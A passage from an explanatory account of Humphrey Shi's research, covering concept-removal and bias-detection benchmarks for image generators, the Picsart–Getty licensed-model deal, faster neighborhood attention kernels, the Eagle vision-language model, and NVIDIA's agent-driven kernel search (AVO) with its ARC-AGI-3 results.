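In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five concept-removal methods on 206 concepts. Their figures include the unmodified model, which is useful because a classifier sometimes misses a concept even when it has not been removed. The table gives their results for Forget-Me-Not when the prompt named the concept directly. The first figure in each pair is for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1.

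| Type of concept | Images without the target: before / after | Unrelated concepts kept: before / after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects | 7.3% / 5.8% | 92.9% / 75.0% |
| Celebrities | 9.5% / 22.0% | 81.7% / 69.8% |
| Art styles | 47.5% / 76.2% | 53.0% / 17.2% |
| Unsafe content | 66.2% / 66.7% | 94.6% / 77.2% |
| Brand logos | 57.2% / 75.8% | 36.5% / 26.5% |

Forget-Me-Not removed almost no objects or unsafe content and still damaged the rest of the model. Celebrities remained recognizable in 78% of images. Styles and logos became rarer, but the model also lost about two thirds of its ability to produce other styles. MACE, a rival method, removed the named object in 98.6% of images and kept 91.6% of unrelated ones, though Wei and colleagues ran it on an older version of Stable Diffusion.

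Lack of tuning may explain part of the gap between these results and the original paper's pictures. Eric Zhang and colleagues had warned that some concepts need individual settings, and testers with 206 concepts probably did not adjust each one by hand. But a method that an expert must tune for every concept is less useful to a company with thousands of removal requests. In both benchmarks, the method also took longer than the advertised 30 seconds, with 350 seconds per concept in *UnlearnCanvas* and averages of 224 to 449 seconds in *EMMA*.

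Other removal methods have problems too. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that existing methods generally fall short in preserving a model's quality, and Wei and colleagues found that removed concepts can return with every method they tested. Still, Forget-Me-Not now looks like an early attempt that later methods have surpassed. In *eval-unlearn* (2026), Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues released a toolkit that compares twelve removal methods but does not include Forget-Me-Not.

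### Finding biases that nobody listed

Someone must name a concept before it can be removed from a model. In most tests for bias in image generators, researchers likewise measured only what they had chosen in advance, such as gender, age or ethnicity. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Sebe's group in Trento and Shi's, used a language model to propose the biases instead. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, named the paper a highlight of its 2024 program.

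The system starts from real captions, such as "A person using a laptop in the kitchen". For each caption, the language model suggests what the image generator might get wrong and writes a question about it with a set of possible answers. The suggestions can include the person's gender, the brand of the laptop or the style of the kitchen. The system drops captions that already contain the answer, since a prompt for a large dog should produce a large dog. The generator then makes several images for each remaining caption, and a third model, which answers questions about pictures, picks one of the possible answers for each image.

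If the answers are evenly spread, OpenBias treats the generator as unbiased. It measures the severity of a bias by

$$1 + \frac{\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)}{\log |C|}$$

where p(c) is the share of images with answer c and |C| is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 for an even spread and 1 if every image gives the same answer. Suppose ten images of "a chef cooking" show nine men and one woman. The score is then about 0.53. An even spread is a reasonable standard for the gender of chefs, but less obviously so for laptop brands, so a high score still needs a person to decide whether it matters.

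On several versions of Stable Diffusion, OpenBias found both familiar biases and new ones concerning people, objects and animals. Its findings agreed well with human judgment and with older methods that test for a fixed list of biases. Papers on rival systems have since reported weaknesses. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method, on a test that included details OpenBias was not designed for, such as spiky hair. *MineTheGap* (2025) presents captions whose biases OpenBias missed. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the caption already mentioned them. Both comparisons come from competitors using their own tests, but they suggest that the biases OpenBias can find still depend heavily on what the language model proposes and what the filter keeps.

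*GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with Shi and Sebe as corresponding authors, added a way to measure how much each word of a prompt contributes to a bias. It found that neutral words can significantly influence bias.

### The Getty Images agreement

The Forget-Me-Not paper had treated clean training data as nearly impossible to obtain. Fifteen months later, in June 2024, Picsart announced that PAIR would build an image generator from scratch and train it only on licensed pictures from Getty Images, the stock photo company. Getty was then suing Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over copyright.

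Picsart's subscribers would get full commercial rights to the images they made, plus an indemnity covering certain legal costs. Getty told Digiday that the deal involved recurring payments instead of a single fee, and both companies could sell the model to their own customers. In the announcement, Shi said the team had been exploring "commercially safe and responsible generative AI". Picsart expected to release the model later that year.

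"Commercially safe" has a narrow legal meaning here. A business that puts a generated picture in an advertisement wants assurance that no photographer will sue over it, and licensed training data with an indemnity largely provides that. Forget-Me-Not also treated privacy and harmful images as safety concerns, and OpenBias discussed safety alongside fairness. A license doesn't resolve these concerns, because a model trained entirely on licensed photographs could still draw nearly every chef as a man, and someone could still use it to make a misleading picture. For copyright, though, licensing is probably the stronger remedy, because it deals with the problem before training and doesn't depend on removing what a model has already learned.

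Shi's time as Picsart's chief scientist ended in April 2025, by the University of Illinois' dates, ten months after the Getty announcement.

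## Georgia Tech and NVIDIA: public aims, faster computation and AI agents (2023–2026)

In August 2023 Shi became an associate professor in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing and taught the computer vision course that autumn. In an interview Georgia Tech published about the appointment, Shi said the name SHI Labs had at some point also stood for "Surpassing Human Intelligence". Shi had started to redefine it as "Service. Humanity. Innovation."

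Shi also said that a gap remained between research in many areas and technology that is "applicable, beneficial, and safe". At Georgia Tech, Shi wanted to work on closing that gap, make AI more accessible, and train students who could lead the field. Shi did not explain in the interview what would make a system safe, or discuss regulation or catastrophic risk.

Shi used "alignment" in a narrower sense than AI safety researchers usually do. Shi wanted a system "better aligned across modalities", meaning one that handled text, images, video and sound consistently, and complained that current systems made attractive pictures but often missed the complexity of the real world and what the user wanted. The main projects that followed were about speed and capability.

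### Making neighborhood attention fast

Neighborhood attention, the group's method from Oregon, saves computation by having each position attend only to its nearest neighbors. By 2024 much of that advantage had disappeared in practice, because programmers elsewhere had written much better GPU kernels for full attention, most famously FlashAttention.

In *Faster Neighborhood Attention*, Hassani, Hwu and Shi (2024) tested the group's old kernels on 5,676 two-dimensional problems, using half precision (16-bit numbers) on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The kernels matched or beat FlashAttention-2 in only 15.8% of the problems.

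Because every query has its own neighborhood, the old kernels handled one query at a time and made poor use of the GPU's special circuits for multiplying matrices. They also wrote every attention weight to the GPU's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic.

The new kernels process a block of neighboring queries together. They load all the keys that any query in the block needs, compute the scores as a matrix multiplication, and discard the scores that fall outside each query's neighborhood. The fastest version also does the whole attention computation in a single kernel, so the attention weights stay in the chip's small, fast memory.

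On the two-dimensional problems, this version ran more than ten times as fast as the old kernels on average and matched or beat FlashAttention-2 in 92.4% of cases. Complete models gained less, since attention is only part of their computation. Existing models based on neighborhood attention ran up to 104% faster and trained up to 39% faster. Shi's CAREER grant supported the research.

The discarded scores are wasted work. If a block has 8×8 queries, each with a 7×7 neighborhood, the neighborhoods together cover 14×14 positions. The kernel therefore computes 196 scores for each query and keeps 49.

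A year later, *Generalized Neighborhood Attention* (Hassani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduced this waste by adding a setting called the stride, which makes a group of adjacent queries share one neighborhood, centered on the middle of the group. A stride of 1 gives ordinary neighborhood attention, and a stride as large as the neighborhood divides the image into separate windows, like those in Swin. Strides in between keep the neighborhoods overlapping but let the kernel skip more blocks of keys, and with suitable sizes it computes no unnecessary scores.

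The team tested this on HunyuanVideo, a video generator built with full attention, without retraining it. Attention took 60.7% of the running time on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. Skipping 91% of the comparisons therefore removes about 55% of the total time, so the model can run at most 2.23 times as fast. The table gives the time for a five-second video and the score on VBench, a benchmark for video generators. The three numbers in a stride refer to time, height and width.

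| Attention used | Comparisons skipped | Seconds per video | VBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 0% | 628 | 83.08% |
| Stride 1×32×8 | 58% | 411 | 83.40% |
| Ordinary neighborhood attention | 91% | 359 | 82.36% |
| Separate windows | 91% | 314 | 80.25% |
| Stride 16×8×8 | 91% | 277 | 82.04% |

The setting in the last row reached the theoretical limit (the times vary by up to 3.5%) and lost about one point of quality. Separate windows were slower and lost almost three points. The small advantage of the 58% setting over full attention is probably due to chance.

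For everyday use, the team recommended a more cautious setting that keeps full attention for the first steps of generation, which fix the overall structure of a picture or video. The abstract reports speedups of 28% to 46%, which match the calculated limits for two other generators, Cosmos-7B and FLUX. The team measured 26% on Cosmos-7B and 45% on FLUX. HunyuanVideo gained 63% with a similar setting.

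Nine of the paper's sixteen authors had an NVIDIA affiliation, including Hassani. Shi, the last author, did not yet have one.

### Eagle

Shi had also worked with NVIDIA on vision-language models, which take in pictures along with text. A vision encoder turns the picture into tokens that a language model can process. Many of these models used CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, at a resolution too low to make small print legible.

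*Eagle* (Min Shi, Fuxiao Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied how to combine several encoders with different strengths, such as object detection, segmentation and text recognition. Min Shi of Georgia Tech and Liu of the University of Maryland did the work as interns at NVIDIA, and Humphrey Shi was a co-author.

Researchers had proposed elaborate ways to merge encoders. *Eagle* compared several of them, on the same data, with two simple methods. The first puts the encoders' tokens one after another. The second, concatenation, joins the tokens for the same place in the image into one longer list of numbers, so the number of tokens doesn't increase. With three encoders, concatenation averaged 690.4 out of 1,000 across the benchmarks, compared with 686.2 for the first method, and it ran faster.

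With two encoders, however, the longer sequence scored higher, 690.5 to 681.5. ConvNeXt, one of the two, had scored 682.1 alone, so adding CLIP by concatenation gained nothing in that test. Concatenation looks like a good default because it needs little compute, but its advantage in accuracy is small and inconsistent.

A change to training mattered more. Many earlier projects had frozen the vision encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while training the language model. When Min Shi and colleagues let CLIP's weights change too, at a higher resolution than CLIP was built for, the average rose from 589.7 to 670.5. They also added a stage that first trains each encoder separately with the same frozen language model, so that all the encoders produce tokens it can use.

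### NVIDIA and code written by agents

Shi joined NVIDIA in November 2025 and kept the Georgia Tech post. NVIDIA's author page lists Shi as vice president of High-Performance AI. The role covers models, algorithms, kernels, compilers and hardware around CUDA, the company's platform for programming GPUs.

Shi was last author on two papers from early 2026 that used agent systems to write kernels, work previously done by hand. An agent system combines a language model with the memory, tools and control loop that let it work on long tasks.

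For *VibeTensor* (2026), Bing Xu, Terry Chen and colleagues had coding agents write a complete software system for deep learning, from the programming interface down to GPU memory management. People gave high-level guidance but did not review each change. The agents checked their work by building the software, running tests and comparing results. The team observed a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work correctly on their own combine into a system that runs more slowly than it should.

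The second paper, from March 2026, introduced Agentic Variation Operators, or AVO. It builds on evolutionary search, which improves a program by repeatedly changing earlier versions and keeping the better results. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure picks earlier versions, a language model writes a new one from them, and the procedure scores it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, argue that this restricts the model too much, because it cannot look things up, test an idea or fix a mistake before submitting its answer. They replace the step that produces a new version with an agent:

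$$\text{Vary}(P_t) = \text{Agent}(P_t, K, f)$$

- **Vary** is the step that produces the next version.
- **Agent** is a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and read documentation.
- **P_t** is the collection of all versions kept up to step t, with their scores.
- **K** is a knowledge base of programming guides, hardware documentation and existing kernels.
- **f** is the scoring function. It gives a speed for each test setting, or zero if the kernel's output is wrong.

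The agent chooses which earlier versions to study, makes a change, tests it and revises it. The system keeps a new version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best one so far. If there is no progress for a long time, a supervisor suggests new directions.

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model and had the agent work on attention kernels for the B200 GPU. The agent ran for seven days without human intervention, tried more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The team compared the result with the kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and with the open-source FlashAttention-4, both of which engineers had spent months optimizing.

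The largest single gain came in version 20, which raised speed by 8.1% for ordinary attention and by 1.6% for causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Fast attention kernels read the keys in blocks and keep a running total, scaled by the largest score so far. If a later block contains a larger score, the kernel must rescale the total. Version 19 checked whether this was necessary and skipped the multiplication if it wasn't, but the check made groups of threads wait for each other. Version 20 always multiplies, using 1 when the largest score hasn't changed. This also allowed a faster way of keeping memory operations in order.

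| Test of the final kernel | Gain over cuDNN | Gain over FlashAttention-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal attention, four sequence lengths used in the search | 0.4% to 3.5% | 5.0% to 10.5% |
| Average over 80 settings, most of them new | 10.0% (faster in 68) | 3.0% (faster in 74) |

The paper's headline figures, 3.5% and 10.5%, are the best cases from the first row. For ordinary attention on shorter sequences, the difference from both FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN was within measurement noise. The wider test is more informative because the agent had tuned its kernel on the first row's settings. It suggests a modest but real speed advantage over FlashAttention-4 and a larger one over cuDNN. The knowledge base included FlashAttention-4's source code, so the agent was improving on expert work it could read.

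The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share the same keys and values. The adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

Results on other tasks varied. In runs of about 11 hours on an older GPU, AVO's kernels were about 31% faster on average than those from the best rival search method. But on one of the three tasks, processing prompts with a compressed form of attention, AVO beat the expert-written reference in only 10.5% of cases. The runs had equal time limits, but the methods may have used different amounts of computation.

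The supervisor seems essential. On one task, the best kernel after 24 hours took 34.57 microseconds without it, compared with 18.39 for the full system. Removing the knowledge base raised the time only to 18.84, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent tended to get stuck in recognizable ways, such as alternating between fast but incorrect kernels and correct but slow ones.

### ARC-AGI-3

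In August 2026 the AVO team reported a result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, game-like environments that come without instructions or a stated goal. A player has to work out the rules by acting. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

NVIDIA reported that AVO, using Claude Opus 5 as its language model, scored 100% on the 25 public environments and completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. The model received each screen as a 64×64 grid of text. The team gave the agent a new interface for the games but kept its design, including the memory and the supervisor.

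The post's subtitle says AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but its main text warns against attributing the whole difference to AVO. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, measured the 30% separately, with a different reasoning setting and test setup. VISTA, a rival agent system, completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions. AVO used about 12% fewer, but the post notes that the comparison cannot show why, because the two systems differ in their memory, their view of the screen and much else. The post also notes that the result covers only the public environments. Developers can study these in advance, so a perfect score on them is less impressive than one on hidden games.

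A system called Tycho reached 100% on the public set before AVO did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* dates Tycho's score July 29, 2026.

Other results better support the post's broader argument that the system around a model strongly affects its performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two setups on semi-private environments. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% with features like the two OpenAI had enabled.

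The top scores on the benchmark are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores in the standard setup still have some room to improve. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. ARC Prize plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. It does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

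In the AVO post, Shi and his co-authors also write that a trustworthy agent system needs performance, reliability and security "designed across the full system", and that these are not properties of the model alone. This is a sensible principle for agents that run for days without human supervision, but the post's evidence is about performance, and it reports no security tests.

CVPR's *2027 Organizing Committee* lists Shi as one of six program chairs, who oversee the selection of papers for the computer vision conference. It gives both NVIDIA and Georgia Tech as Shi's affiliations. Nicu Sebe, who worked with Shi on OpenBias, is also a program chair.
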